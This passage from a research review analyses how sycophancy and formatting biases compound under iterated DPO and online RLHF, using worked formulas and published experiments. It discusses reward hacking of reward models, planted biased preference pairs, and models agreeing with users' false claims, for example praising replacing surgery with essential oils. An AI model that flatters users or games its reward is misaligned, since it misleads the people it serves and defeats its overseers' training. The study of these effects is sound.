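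With Δ = 0.2 and β = 0.2, each round multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.72. If every round instead uses the original model as its reference, the optimum is the same each time, so agreement stays at its first-round level.

| Round | Reference is the last checkpoint | Reference is always the original model | β at which one run matches the last-checkpoint result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% | – |
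| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 28% | 12.5% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 51% | 12.5% | 0.067 |
| 4 | 74% | 12.5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 89% | 12.5% | 0.04 |

The last column follows from the formula, because k rounds at β have the same optimum as a single run at β/k. A single run with β = 0.04 would also take agreement from 5 to 89 percent, so accumulated optimization is enough to explain the compounding. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses the same identity to approximate models trained with other penalties without retraining them.

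The percentage rises by 7.5, 15 and 23 points in the first three rounds, while the log-odds rise by exactly 1 each time. The percentage gains grow only because a given change in log-odds moves a percentage most when it is near 50. Researchers can therefore use log-odds to check for a further cause in a real training run. If rounds of equal strength raise the log-odds by more each time, something else may be contributing, such as changes in raters' preferences, though unequal spreads of reward in the two groups could also produce this pattern.

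A smaller lean also increases agreement, but over more rounds. If raters chose the agreeing answer in 52 percent of mixed pairs (Δ = 0.08), agreement would rise from 5 to 28 percent in five rounds and reach 89 percent after 12 to 13 rounds.

A team that monitors only the distance moved in each round could also miss the change. In the worked example, each round moves the policy a KL divergence of at most 0.12 from that round's reference, but after five rounds its divergence from the original model is 2.3.

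A sycophancy test after the first round can mislead too, if prompts differ. Suppose the model starts at 1 percent agreement on half of the prompts, where the reward favors agreement by 0.3, and at 50 percent on the other half, where the reward favors correction by 0.1. With β = 0.2, average agreement falls from 25.5 to 21 percent in the first round, because agreement initially changes more on the prompts that start at 50 percent. It then rises to 33 percent by the third round and 51 percent by the fifth. Mixtures like this are realistic, since Shapira and colleagues measured a positive gap on only about 30 to 40 percent of their test prompts.

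### How developers choose the reference

Whether a lean compounds therefore depends on whether the reference policy is fixed or updated between rounds, a detail that descriptions of iterated training often mention only in passing. According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), iterated DPO typically uses the previous round's policy as the next reference, so any error in that policy carries forward into the next objective. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* that updating the reference lets the policy keep moving away from where it began, whereas a fixed reference preserves the original target.

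Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, observed a similar contrast in small experiments. They gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and ran repeated cycles of DPO. When each cycle started from the last checkpoint and used it as the reference, the trait often kept growing, in some runs until it was extreme. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the trait mostly did not grow. This is only a partial test of the formula. In the main setup, Roe and colleagues always labeled the latest model's answer as preferred to the initial model's, so the training signal changed as the model did. They also did not test sycophancy with DPO.

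A fixed reference offers little protection if the penalty is tiny. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained with β = 0.0001. At that value, a gap of 0.2 would multiply the odds of agreement by exp(2,000), so the ideal policy would essentially always agree. In practice, the amount of training rather than β limits how far the policy moves. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that some recent projects have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

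### What the idealized analysis omits

Real training rounds stop short of their optimum, so the path training takes can also affect the result. Ackermann and colleagues derived the same equivalence between resetting the reference and shrinking the penalty, assuming each round converges. When they tried shrinking the penalty in practice, it helped but did not match actual resets. The numbers in the table are best read as the optimum for a given reward and penalty, and a real run may fall well short of them.

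Real models also share parameters across prompts, so a model that learns to agree about one subject may become more agreeable about others, or may learn from corrections elsewhere to agree less. The formula doesn't predict which will happen, because the ideal policy adjusts its answers to each prompt separately.

The reward model is trained on limited data and makes errors that the policy can exploit. Wolf and colleagues tested whether retraining the reward model on new preferences each round would help, using a small policy (410 million parameters) and a larger reward model that stood in for human raters. Over four rounds, the retrained reward models came closer to the simulated raters' preferences, and the policy exploited their errors less. Resetting the policy to its supervised starting point each round was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the last checkpoint began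 each round further from the original model, and those that had learned to exploit the reward model had trouble recovering.

These experiments measured overall answer quality, not sycophancy. Fresh labels can remove a lean toward agreement if it exists only because the reward model misjudged unfamiliar answers, but not if the raters share it, because a more accurate reward model would then reproduce it more faithfully.

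Raters' preferences may also change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyzed a loop in which users choose among a model's outputs, the next model learns to imitate the chosen ones, and users' tastes shift toward what the model produces. They proved that if one output starts with a large enough advantage, the model eventually produces only that output. Mixing in enough reference data every round prevents this and leads to the same outcome from any starting point. If users came to expect agreement in this way, Δ would grow from round to round, and sycophancy would rise faster than the formula predicts. But the result about a single output taking over applies only when that output already has more than three quarters of the probability and users already favor it, so it does not show that a tendency present in 5 percent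 of answers would take over.

The remaining omission is that on-policy training can reinforce only the answers the policy writes, which works against amplification when agreement starts out rare. The change in one round is proportional to p(1 − p), so, as Shapira and colleagues point out, a base model that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, leaves almost nothing to amplify. In the idealized calculation, a low starting rate only delays the result. With the same Δ and β, agreement passes 50 percent in the third round from a 5 percent start, in the seventh from 0.1 percent, and in the fourteenth from one in a million. In actual training, however, a model that agrees with a particular mistake once in a million attempts will probably never do so, and the reward model will then never score that answer.

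## Why scoring a model's own answers differs from learning from a fixed dataset

Online training usually produces better-rated models than offline training from the same human comparisons. In theory, offline DPO and reward-model training produce the same policy, so a lean toward agreement should grow equally under either. But that equivalence assumes that the comparisons cover every answer the policy might give, and real datasets don't cover them all.

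### One prompt with three answers

Suppose a user wrongly believes that India grew the most rice in 2020. Before training, the model corrects the user bluntly 60 percent of the time, corrects them politely 35 percent of the time, and warmly agrees 5 percent of the time. The dataset has many comparisons between the two corrections, and raters chose the polite one 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. It has no comparisons that include the agreeing answer, so an audit would find no pairs for this prompt that mix agreement with correction.

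DPO's loss on this dataset depends only on how likely the polite correction is relative to the blunt one. With β = 0.5, the loss is lowest when that ratio is 4.3 to 1 (the starting ratio of 35 to 60, multiplied by exp(1/0.5)). The dataset therefore doesn't determine how often the policy agrees. A policy that agrees 5 percent of the time and one that agrees 90 percent of the time both reach the minimum if they split their remaining answers between polite and blunt corrections in that ratio.

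In online training, the reward model fills this gap. It gives a score to any text, including answers unlike anything the raters compared, and the optimal policy's rate of agreement depends on that extrapolated score. If the blunt correction scores 0 and the polite one scores 1, the possibilities include:

| Score for the agreeing answer | What the reward model might have learned elsewhere | Agreement at the optimum (β = 0.5) |
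|---|---|---|
| 2 | Warmer answers are better | 46% |
| 1 | Politeness matters, accuracy doesn't | 10% |
| 0 | Errors cancel out the benefit of politeness | 1.5% |
| −1 | Errors are worse than bluntness | 0.2% |

The raters' choices on this prompt fit every row equally well.

### Global and partial coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, worked out how much coverage each method needs. They limit the ratio between how often a trained policy gives an answer and how often the answer comes up in the data:

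π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C, for every prompt x and answer y

The reference model π_ref appears here because the analysis assumes it wrote the answers in the dataset. Global coverage requires a single finite C that works for every possible policy, while partial coverage requires this only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

DPO and reward-model training both learn rewards that are slightly wrong on the data. The resulting loss in performance is at most proportional to C times the root-mean-square error on that data. The bound for DPO uses the C from global coverage, while the bound for reward-model training uses the C from partial coverage, which is never larger and can be much smaller.

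Song and colleagues also proved that DPO can fail badly without global coverage. Their example has three possible answers, and the reference model never gives the third. Suppose DPO's implicit rewards for the first two are both too low by 0.05. With β = 0.5, each of those answers gets exp(−0.1), or 90.5 percent, of the probability it should have, and the remaining 9.5 percent goes to the third answer. The KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, because the policy sometimes gives an answer that the reference model never gives.

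Reward-model training avoids this failure if the scores are bounded, which developers can ensure by clipping or normalizing them. If no score is larger than R in absolute value, the optimal policy stays within a KL divergence of 2R/β of the reference model. This rules out answers that the reference model never writes, but does little to limit answers that the reference model writes occasionally. In the rice example, with scores up to 2 and β = 0.5, the limit is 8. A policy that always agreed with the user would have a divergence of log(20), or about 3, which is well within that limit.

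Fresh samples also matter for the KL penalty, even when nobody scores them. KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's own answers, so estimating it requires samples from the current policy. DPO's loss contains the same log ratio, but only for answers in the dataset, and it doesn't change if the policy starts producing other answers. To test whether this matters, Song and colleagues added a penalty estimated on fresh, unlabeled answers to ordinary DPO. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 69 to 49 and the win rate rose from 44 to 50.5 percent. Full online training still does better, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that coverage may not explain all of its advantage.

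Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, question whether coverage is the right explanation at all. They proved that offline and online methods have the same set of optimal policies whatever the coverage, provided that optimization is exact and that the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions. The rice example is consistent with this. In every row of the table, the polite correction is 4.3 times as likely as the blunt one, so every row is also an optimum for DPO. But when coverage is poor, the shared set is large, and two runs can both be optimal while one agrees with the user 200 times as often as the other. (Song and colleagues get a difference between the methods because they bound the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit rewards.)

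It is hard to predict which optimum offline DPO reaches. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem that training on the DPO loss leaves an answer's probability unchanged if the answer never appears in the comparisons. This is reasonable for a model that adjusts each answer separately, but in a neural network an update on one pair also affects other answers. Song and colleagues show that, in a simple model with shared features, DPO can make the best answer more likely even though it is missing from the data, without making any answer in the data more likely. Offline training can therefore extrapolate too, and a dataset without agreeing answers does not guarantee that the policy's rate of agreement stays the same.

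### The comparison at equal distance

These theorems concern optima and worst cases. Several groups have also compared the methods in actual training runs. The experiments described here measured the reward itself or answer quality, usually as judged by another model, but none measured sycophancy.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, a careful early comparison from Google DeepMind, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to stand in for human raters and used it to relabel four public datasets. In the offline runs, they trained a policy directly on these labels. In the online runs, they trained a smaller preference model on the same labels and used it to judge the policy's own answers. Both used the same loss, a close relative of DPO. They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model.

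At a given distance, online training generally gave better answers than offline training, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. Under both methods, answer quality rose with distance and then fell, as the policies began to exploit errors in what they were optimizing. Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations for the gap.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
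| Online training covers more varied answers | Train offline on all the answers from an online run, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The fixed answers are of poor quality | Train offline on answers from the final online policies | Little improvement |
| Offline policies are worse at telling which answer is better | Compare each policy's accuracy on pairs with the quality of its writing | Offline policies were less accurate than the preference model, but higher accuracy did not go with better writing |
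| The loss contrasts two answers | Use a loss that only imitates the better answer | The gap mostly remained, but shuffled online answers now worked about as well as online training |
| The policies are too small | Train policies of up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed, but slowly |

The first result is hard to explain by coverage alone, because the shuffled dataset contained exactly the same answers and labels as the online run, only in a different order. Complete shuffling did harm, but a small amount did not. The policy apparently learns most from an answer when it is likely to write that answer itself. Consistent with this, offline training worked better on pairs with at least one answer from the starting policy.

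These tests show that none of the five explanations accounts for the whole gap, at least for the contrastive loss and the mostly small policies (770 million parameters) in the main experiments. Coverage may still matter in combination with other factors, as the Chatbot Arena exception suggests.

### When fresh answers help

Online training helps more when the starting model rarely writes high-reward answers. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) built artificial tasks in which the reward depended only on an answer's length. When the reward favored extremely short answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, training on more recent samples from the model worked better. When it favored answers of about average length, using more recent samples made little difference. The gain was largest when high-reward answers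 were rare and the preference data were also unlike the model's usual output.

Swamy and colleagues use information theory to argue that sampling from a policy creates no new information about what people prefer, and that summarizing the comparisons in a reward model can only lose some. Online training must therefore make better use of the same information.

A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports a controlled experiment comparing offline and online training on summarization. Both methods used the DPO loss, the same starting checkpoint, the same human comparisons and the same number of gradient steps. The offline model beat human-written summaries 50 percent of the time, and the online model beat them 56 percent of the time. A second pass of offline training reached 52 percent, while online training that started from the offline model reached 59 percent.

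The paper argues that online training does better because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and online training then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while offline training has to search among all policies. If this is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is no easier than writing. It nearly did in a test with two-word summaries, where online training raised the win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2 percent. In a second test, where the reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, online training did not help.

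### What later comparisons changed

The 2024 studies mostly used small models and compared offline training with fully online training. Lanchantin and colleagues also tested schedules in between. Their offline run trained on answers from the starting model, so it differed from the others mainly in never refreshing them. When they refreshed the answers every 10 updates, the model won 82 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, versus 83 percent for the fully online model. On a set of 500 math problems with mechanically checked answers, refreshing every 100 updates gave 59 percent accuracy, the same as fully online training, while offline training gave 54 percent. Most of the benefit thus comes from refreshing the answers fairly often, which agrees with the finding that light shuffling is harmless. Unlike Tang and colleagues, however, they compared each method's best checkpoint rather than checkpoints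 at equal distance, so some of the gap may reflect stronger optimization.

Online data is not always better. Sun, Li and colleagues trained models for two rounds with every combination of fixed and freshly sampled answers (*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, 2025, ICLR 2026). The same preference model labeled both kinds. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

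| Starting point | Before | After a round on fixed answers | After a round on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, fine-tuned on examples | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, after one round on fixed answers | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Sun and colleagues explain this pattern with two stages. A model that still writes poor answers learns more from a diverse set of other models' answers, because its own samples rarely include a good one. Once its answers are good enough, it learns more from its own. To tell which stage a model is in, Sun and colleagues have the preference model compare its answers with those in the fixed dataset. Llama-3's answers won 62 percent of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40 percent and Phi-2's 23 percent, and the test correctly predicted which kind of data was better for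 each. It failed in one of the nine cases in the main experiment. After a first round of training on its own answers, Zephyr won 58 percent of comparisons but still gained more from the fixed data.

Mixing fixed data with the model's own answers can also work. Pan and colleagues found that replacing 10 percent of a good fixed dataset with pairs containing the model's own answers raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4. With a poorer dataset, the gain was about 2 points.

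### Extrapolated rewards for agreement

The studies above suggest how online training could produce agreement that the comparisons never rewarded, though none tested this. Tang and colleagues' preference model was accurate on the policy's early answers but became less accurate as training moved the policy away from the original data. Such errors need not favor agreement, but if they do, online training will find and reinforce the agreeing answers.

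Two of the findings make that more worrying. Tajwar and colleagues' results imply that online training has its greatest advantage when high-reward answers are rare at the start, as agreeing answers would be in a model that usually corrects its users. And if online training works well because reward models learn simple rules, some of those rules may be wrong. A reward model can detect from the conversation alone that an answer is warm and takes the user's side, but detecting that the user is wrong also requires knowledge of the facts. A rule that favors agreement could therefore be easier to learn than one that favors accuracy, especially from a dataset where most users are right.

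The same mechanism can reduce sycophancy. If a reward model has learned from other prompts to give factual errors low scores, it will also give the agreeing answer a low score, even though no rater compared that answer on this prompt. In the last row of the rice table, online training cuts agreement from 5 percent to 0.2 percent. Training on a fixed dataset without any agreeing answers does not directly push the model away from them.

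### What fresh labels can correct

People can also check the extrapolation by labeling the policy's new answers. Suppose the reward model's extrapolated value in the rice example is 2, and the policy comes to agree 46 percent of the time. If the team now samples two answers to each of 1,000 similar prompts, about half of the pairs will be mixed, with one answer that agrees and one that doesn't. The share would have been about one in ten before training, and the fixed dataset had no mixed pairs. About 200 mixed pairs are enough to detect a 60 to 40 preference, by the sample-size formula used earlier for audits, so the drift toward agreement would give the team more than enough.

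The effect of the new labels depends on which answer people prefer. If they choose the polite correction over the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time, the agreeing answer's reward falls from 2 to about 0.6. Retraining the original model with the same β then leaves agreement at 5 percent, where it began. If they choose the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time, its reward falls only to 1.2, and agreement ends at 15 percent.

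Only new judgments can correct the reward model's guess. If the original reward model labels each round's pairs, the new labels reflect its same guess of 2. Tajwar and colleagues therefore class this kind of on-policy training as a form of offline learning. Human labels arrive a round late, after the policy has already optimized the mistaken guess. If the team continues from that policy instead of restarting, experiments by Wolf and colleagues suggest that the correction may be incomplete.

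## Experiments on how other biases grow over rounds

The comparisons of online and offline training described so far measured answer quality. To track unwanted habits, several groups have instead measured length and counted lists, bold text and exclamation marks. These features are convenient stand-ins for sycophancy. A short program can find every bulleted list or bold phrase, whereas graders can disagree about whether an answer is sycophantic. Researchers can also remove the bolding from an answer to get two otherwise identical versions, so any preference between them must be due to the formatting, and they can add a known number of such pairs to a dataset.

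### Planting a bias in the reward model

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, ran the fullest experiment of this kind. They removed pairs that contained the formatting under study from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labeled by GPT-4, which left about 71,600 comparisons. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without that formatting. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 matched pairs for each kind of formatting.

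| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Approximate number | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | – | 79.5% |

Each column comes from reward models whose training data contained only that kind of planted pair. A hundred pairs were enough to produce a clear preference for lists. The percentages show how often the formatted version scored higher, not by how much, so the Bradley-Terry formula can't convert them into a reward gap.

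Whether an audit would catch the planted pairs depends on which comparisons the auditor includes. Across all 72,000 comparisons, the 500 planted pairs add only 0.7 percentage points to the difference in how often preferred and rejected answers use bold. Among pairs that differ in bold text, however, the bold answer is preferred in all 500. The bias toward unwarranted agreement in HH-RLHF is different because it is weak and spread over many pairs. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how a bias grows once the reward model has learned it than about whether audits miss it.

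For the first row of the table, the formatted answers had been removed, so an audit would have had no relevant pairs to examine. The reward model still scored the bold version higher 57.5 percent of the time. That is only about two standard errors above an even split, but it fits the earlier point that a reward model also scores answers unlike any it learned from. Zhang and colleagues built their reward models from the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already uses a lot of bold text, so the preference may have come from there. When they trained that same chat model with DPO against the reward model trained without planted pairs, it used bold text and lists even more.

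### Three ways to optimize the same reward

For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used a reward model with both planted biases (about 500 bold pairs and 1,000 list pairs). The policy was a version of Llama-3-8B trained only on example answers, and it almost never used bold text.

In the offline run, this starting model wrote five answers to each of nearly 60,000 prompts. The reward model scored them once, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst answer to each prompt. The iterated DPO run split the same prompts into three sets of about 20,000. The latest model wrote the answers for each set and also became the new reference model. Both runs used the reward model the same number of times. A third run used PPO.

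| | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterated DPO, after three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

After one round on about 20,000 pairs, the iterated model was about as biased as the offline model trained on 60,000, which puts it near 4 percent for bold text and 45 percent for lists. Two more rounds raised these figures to 27 and 56 percent. Tripling the fixed data had added little bias. This makes sense if formatting is a general habit, because extra prompts teach the same habit again, while updating the reference model shifts the optimum in every round.

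Only about one answer in 270 had bold text at first, but five answers to each of 19,000 prompts would include about 350 with bold text, which is enough for training to reinforce.

If the first-round model matched the offline one, growth in log-odds slowed after the first round. The log-odds of bold text rose by about 2.5 in the first round and by 2.1 in the next two combined, and those of lists rose by 0.8 and then 0.4. In percentages, bold text grew faster in the later rounds, gaining about 4 points in the first round and 23 in the next two. If every round had moved the log-odds as far as the first, 86 percent of answers would have ended up with bold text and 80 percent with lists. Accumulated optimization against a fixed reward is more than enough to explain the growth, and there is no sign here of an additional self-reinforcing effect.

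The experiment shows that online training can produce a much more biased policy from the same reward model. It does not show whether an offline run that moved as far from the starting model would have been less biased, because the runs in the table did not move equally far. The iterated run was probably just optimized harder. After its first round, its win rate was 20.7 percent, close to the offline model's 21.4 percent, and its level of bias was also similar. Both then rose further. PPO also had a weaker KL penalty, with a coefficient that started at 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO.

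The offline run was also unusual because it trained on the starting model's own answers rather than other models' answers. The comparison therefore measures the effect of refreshing both the answers and the reference, but can't separate their effects.

### The same growth without planted pairs

Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the iterated run with an unbiased reward model, so the table doesn't show how much of the growth came from the planted pairs. Ordinary preference data may be enough to cause such growth. Dong and colleagues had trained a model with iterated DPO from the same starting model but without planted pairs, and Zhang and colleagues found that it used bold text in 41.5 percent of its answers and lists in 48.7 percent.

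The comparisons from that project favor bold text only slightly. Among 700,000 pairs, 2.4 percent of preferred answers had bold text, compared with 1.7 percent of rejected ones. If no pair had bold text in both answers, the bold answer won 58 percent of the pairs in which only one answer used it. If some pairs did, the figure is higher. In HH-RLHF, the agreeing answer coincidentally also won 58 percent of the time when only one answer agreed inappropriately.

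A reward model trained on these comparisons scored the bold version higher in 95.5 percent of Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs. This is consistent with the 58 percent figure because matched pairs differ only in bold text, so even a small bonus for it nearly always decides the result. In ordinary pairs, other differences between the answers can outweigh that bonus. The preferred answers were also longer, averaging 167 words compared with 140, and raters may have chosen them for their length or content rather than for bold text. If so, the reward model learned to reward something the raters did not care about, and the same could happen with agreement.

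This is the closest natural parallel to the claim about sycophancy, but it supports only part of that claim. An audit that checked for a bias toward bold text would have found it, since nearly 30,000 answers in the dataset had bold text.

Answer length grew in a similar way in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for one round on fixed pairs and two rounds on its own answers, always with the latest checkpoint as the reference. Its average answer length rose by half in the first round. By the end of the third it had quadrupled, to nearly three times that of GPT-4. Extra passes over the fixed pairs brought no significant gains. The final model won 57.6 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, but only 45.5 percent after adjustment for length. When Liu and colleagues added a length penalty from the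 second round on, answers stayed about as long as after the first round, and the adjusted win rate reached 50.5 percent.

Optimization can weaken some habits while strengthening others. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, trained Google's Gemma-2-9B for one round on its own answers, using three ordinary reward models in separate runs. All three runs produced longer answers with more bold text, but in one run exclamation marks fell from 0.42 to 0.24 per answer. In tests on matched pairs, that run's reward model had scored the version with bold text higher 95.5 percent of the time and the version with exclamation marks higher only 28.5 percent of the time. Each habit moved in the direction that the reward model favored, as the theory predicts, although the benchmark had only 80 questions.

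Reducing one bias can increase another. When Shinoda and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from a different reward model's scores, answers became shorter than before training, but exclamation marks rose to 0.66 per answer, compared with 0.50 without the penalty. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that other researchers had retrained to remove several known biases. It scored the list version higher in 84 percent of matched pairs, up from 68.5 percent before retraining.

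### When the newer model always wins

Roe and colleagues studied traits broader than surface features such as formatting. They used the repeated cycles of DPO introduced earlier, in which the latest model's answer is always preferred over the initial model's. They first trained a small Qwen model on 100 pairs that favored a trait, then used 40 to 160 pairs in each later cycle. Another model then scored the answers to 12 test questions for the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100.

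When each cycle continued from the previous cycle's checkpoint, belief in luck and "bliss" (an effusive mystical tone) grew strongly. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment (here, a tendency to give reckless advice) hardly grew. The models in the early cycles scored about the same as the untouched model, so the growth started from a difference too small for the test to detect. Answers stayed coherent in most runs, although sentences in the bliss runs became very short.

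Continuing from the last checkpoint was not enough by itself to make the traits grow significantly. Roe and colleagues also ran repeated cycles in which a model wrote documents and then learned to imitate them, without ever resetting it, and the traits did not grow significantly. The DPO runs differed because their preference always pointed away from the initial model.

Among the DPO runs that restarted from the initial model, the main exception to the general lack of growth combined a large dataset with a learning rate that did not decay, and even there the growth stopped after the second cycle. It would be easy to conclude that restarting makes growth impossible, but the DPO formula suggests a less comfortable explanation (the calculation is not in the paper). Let L be the amount by which the trait's log-odds have risen since the initial model. If the latest model's answer always beats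 the initial model's, the pairs imply a reward that favors the trait by L. Fully optimizing on them would give

new L = L / β when the cycle restarts from the initial model

new L = L + L / β when it continues from the last checkpoint

With β = 0.1, each cycle would multiply L by 10 with restarting and by 11 without it, so restarting would make almost no difference. Roe and colleagues used values of β from 0.025 to 0.4, all small enough for L to grow even with restarting. The restarted runs probably stayed level because one pass over so few pairs left training far short of the optimum. Restarting is therefore a weaker safeguard when preferences follow the model than when the reward is fixed.

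The rule that the newer answer always wins was an assumption meant to represent users whose tastes drift toward whatever the latest model does. Real raters compare the answers, and if they chose the more sycophantic one 55 percent of the time, the signal would be much weaker and would not automatically strengthen with each cycle.

Sycophancy was one of the paper's seven traits, but Roe and colleagues tested it only in runs where the model imitated its own answers, without any preference. It grew in a few of those runs. When they repeated these few from the same seeded model with new random seeds, sycophancy grew in 5 of 40 attempts. When they also retrained the seeded model, it grew in none of 40. Imitation alone seems an unreliable way to amplify sycophancy. In the runs where sycophancy grew, the model remained fluent as it praised plans such as replacing surgery with essential oils. Models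 that had become extremely hopeless or lucky through imitation often just repeated phrases or emojis, which a developer would find much easier to spot.

### Refreshing the reward model

The reward model stayed fixed in all of these experiments except Roe and colleagues'. Wolf and colleagues retrained theirs in each of four rounds, using their simulated raters' judgments of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. They also compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

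| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Pool all rounds, sample from all rounds, or keep only the latest | Pooling worked best |
| Reward models | Use the latest, combine the scores of all of them, or average their weights | Little difference, though combining scores worked better with larger reward models |
| Starting policy | Restart from the supervised model, continue from the last policy, or blend the two | Restarting was most robust and continuing was worst |

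In the first round, answer quality collapsed once the policy reached a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point, because the policy was exploiting the reward model's errors. By the fourth round, the restarted policies kept positive scores even at that divergence, regardless of how the team had combined the comparisons. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between the reward model and the simulated raters remained after the fourth.

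The policy that continued from the last checkpoint exploited the reward model again in the second round, and its average score from the simulated raters did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A matching run that sampled comparisons the same way but restarted the policy improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the policy's answers becoming less varied. Blending the old and new policies gave steady gains but could not recover the worst runs.

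If the bias had been agreement, pooling would also have preserved the raters' earlier judgments about it. Early rounds contain the most mixed pairs, because the policy has not yet settled on one kind of answer. Later, when it nearly always agrees, new comparisons contain few corrections. Keeping the old pairs would then help if the raters preferred corrections and do harm if they did not.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) followed a bias through five such rounds. They began with a model whose better answers also tended to carry the bias, so a judge choosing on quality also rewarded the bias. In each round, they pooled the comparisons, retrained the reward model and restarted the policy. The bias rose steeply in the first three rounds and more slowly in the fourth. The fifth round largely suppressed it, because by then both answers in most new pairs carried the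 bias and the comparisons no longer favored it. Answer quality also improved less in that round.

### From formatting to agreement

Whether an answer uses a list or bold text depends only on the answer, but whether it is sycophantic also depends on what the user said and whether it was true, so "Yes, you're right" can be sycophantic in one conversation and correct in another. A reward for bold text can therefore push in the same direction on almost every prompt, and what the policy learns from one prompt carries over to other prompts. A reward for agreement may push toward agreement on some mistaken claims and away from it on others, as it did across Shapira and colleagues' test prompts, so agreement will probably grow more slowly and less evenly than bold text did.

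A policy can also change its format more easily than it can improve its content, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Bold text doesn't make an answer less accurate, but endorsing a false claim does, and raters usually reward accuracy too. Praise is more like bold text, since a compliment can precede almost any answer without changing the rest of it. On this reasoning, the formatting results should carry over better to validation and flattery than to agreement about facts.

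Of the features Zhang and colleagues measured, the closest to agreement was an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here are five countries." They tested seven preference models, including GPT-4. Six favored bold text, but only three favored affirmative openings, while three clearly disfavored them and one was close to neutral. If preference models vary as much on agreement, its growth will depend heavily on which reward model a developer uses. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy to see whether affirmative openings increased.

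Raters also find agreement harder to notice than length or formatting. Anyone can see that an answer is too long or full of bold text, and Liu and colleagues' remedy required only a count of words or tokens. But a rater who doesn't know which country grew the most rice in 2020 can't tell which of two confident answers is correct. Not knowing doesn't by itself make raters favor agreement, because they will choose on other grounds. If they already favor it, however, they would keep rewarding it in fresh labels long after they had tired of bold text.

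## Experiments that train on a model's own answers and measure sycophancy

When a model trains on its own answers, sycophancy increases less consistently than the use of bold text or lists. Some forms of sycophancy rise while others fall, and the direction depends heavily on the reward model. Most of these experiments have no offline run for comparison, so they can test whether on-policy training strengthens a tendency to agree, but not whether offline training would have done the same.

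### Different forms, different directions

Sharma and colleagues tracked three forms of sycophancy during the reinforcement learning stage of Anthropic's Claude 2. They measured feedback sycophancy by comparing the model's comments on a text when the user claimed to like it with its comments when the user claimed to dislike it. They measured answer sycophancy by how much accuracy changed when the user tentatively suggested an answer. In the test for mimicry sycophancy, the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, and a response counted as sycophantic if it repeated the error without naming the correct poet.

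Feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during training, but the paper reports no rise in answer sycophancy. The researchers repeated the measurements on an older assistant, trained against a different reward model with 52 billion parameters. In that assistant, feedback sycophancy rose again and answer sycophancy also rose, but mimicry sycophancy showed no clear trend.

Both reward models were trained partly on HH-RLHF. When exactly one answer in a pair from that dataset agreed inappropriately, raters preferred it 58 percent of the time. These runs therefore combine a small preference for sycophancy in the data with some growth in sycophancy during on-policy training. They are weak evidence that the preference caused the growth, because no comparison run used a reward without that preference, and Claude 2's reward model was also trained on AI judgments about harmlessness. Claude 2 was also already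 sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it during training, and this one did not.

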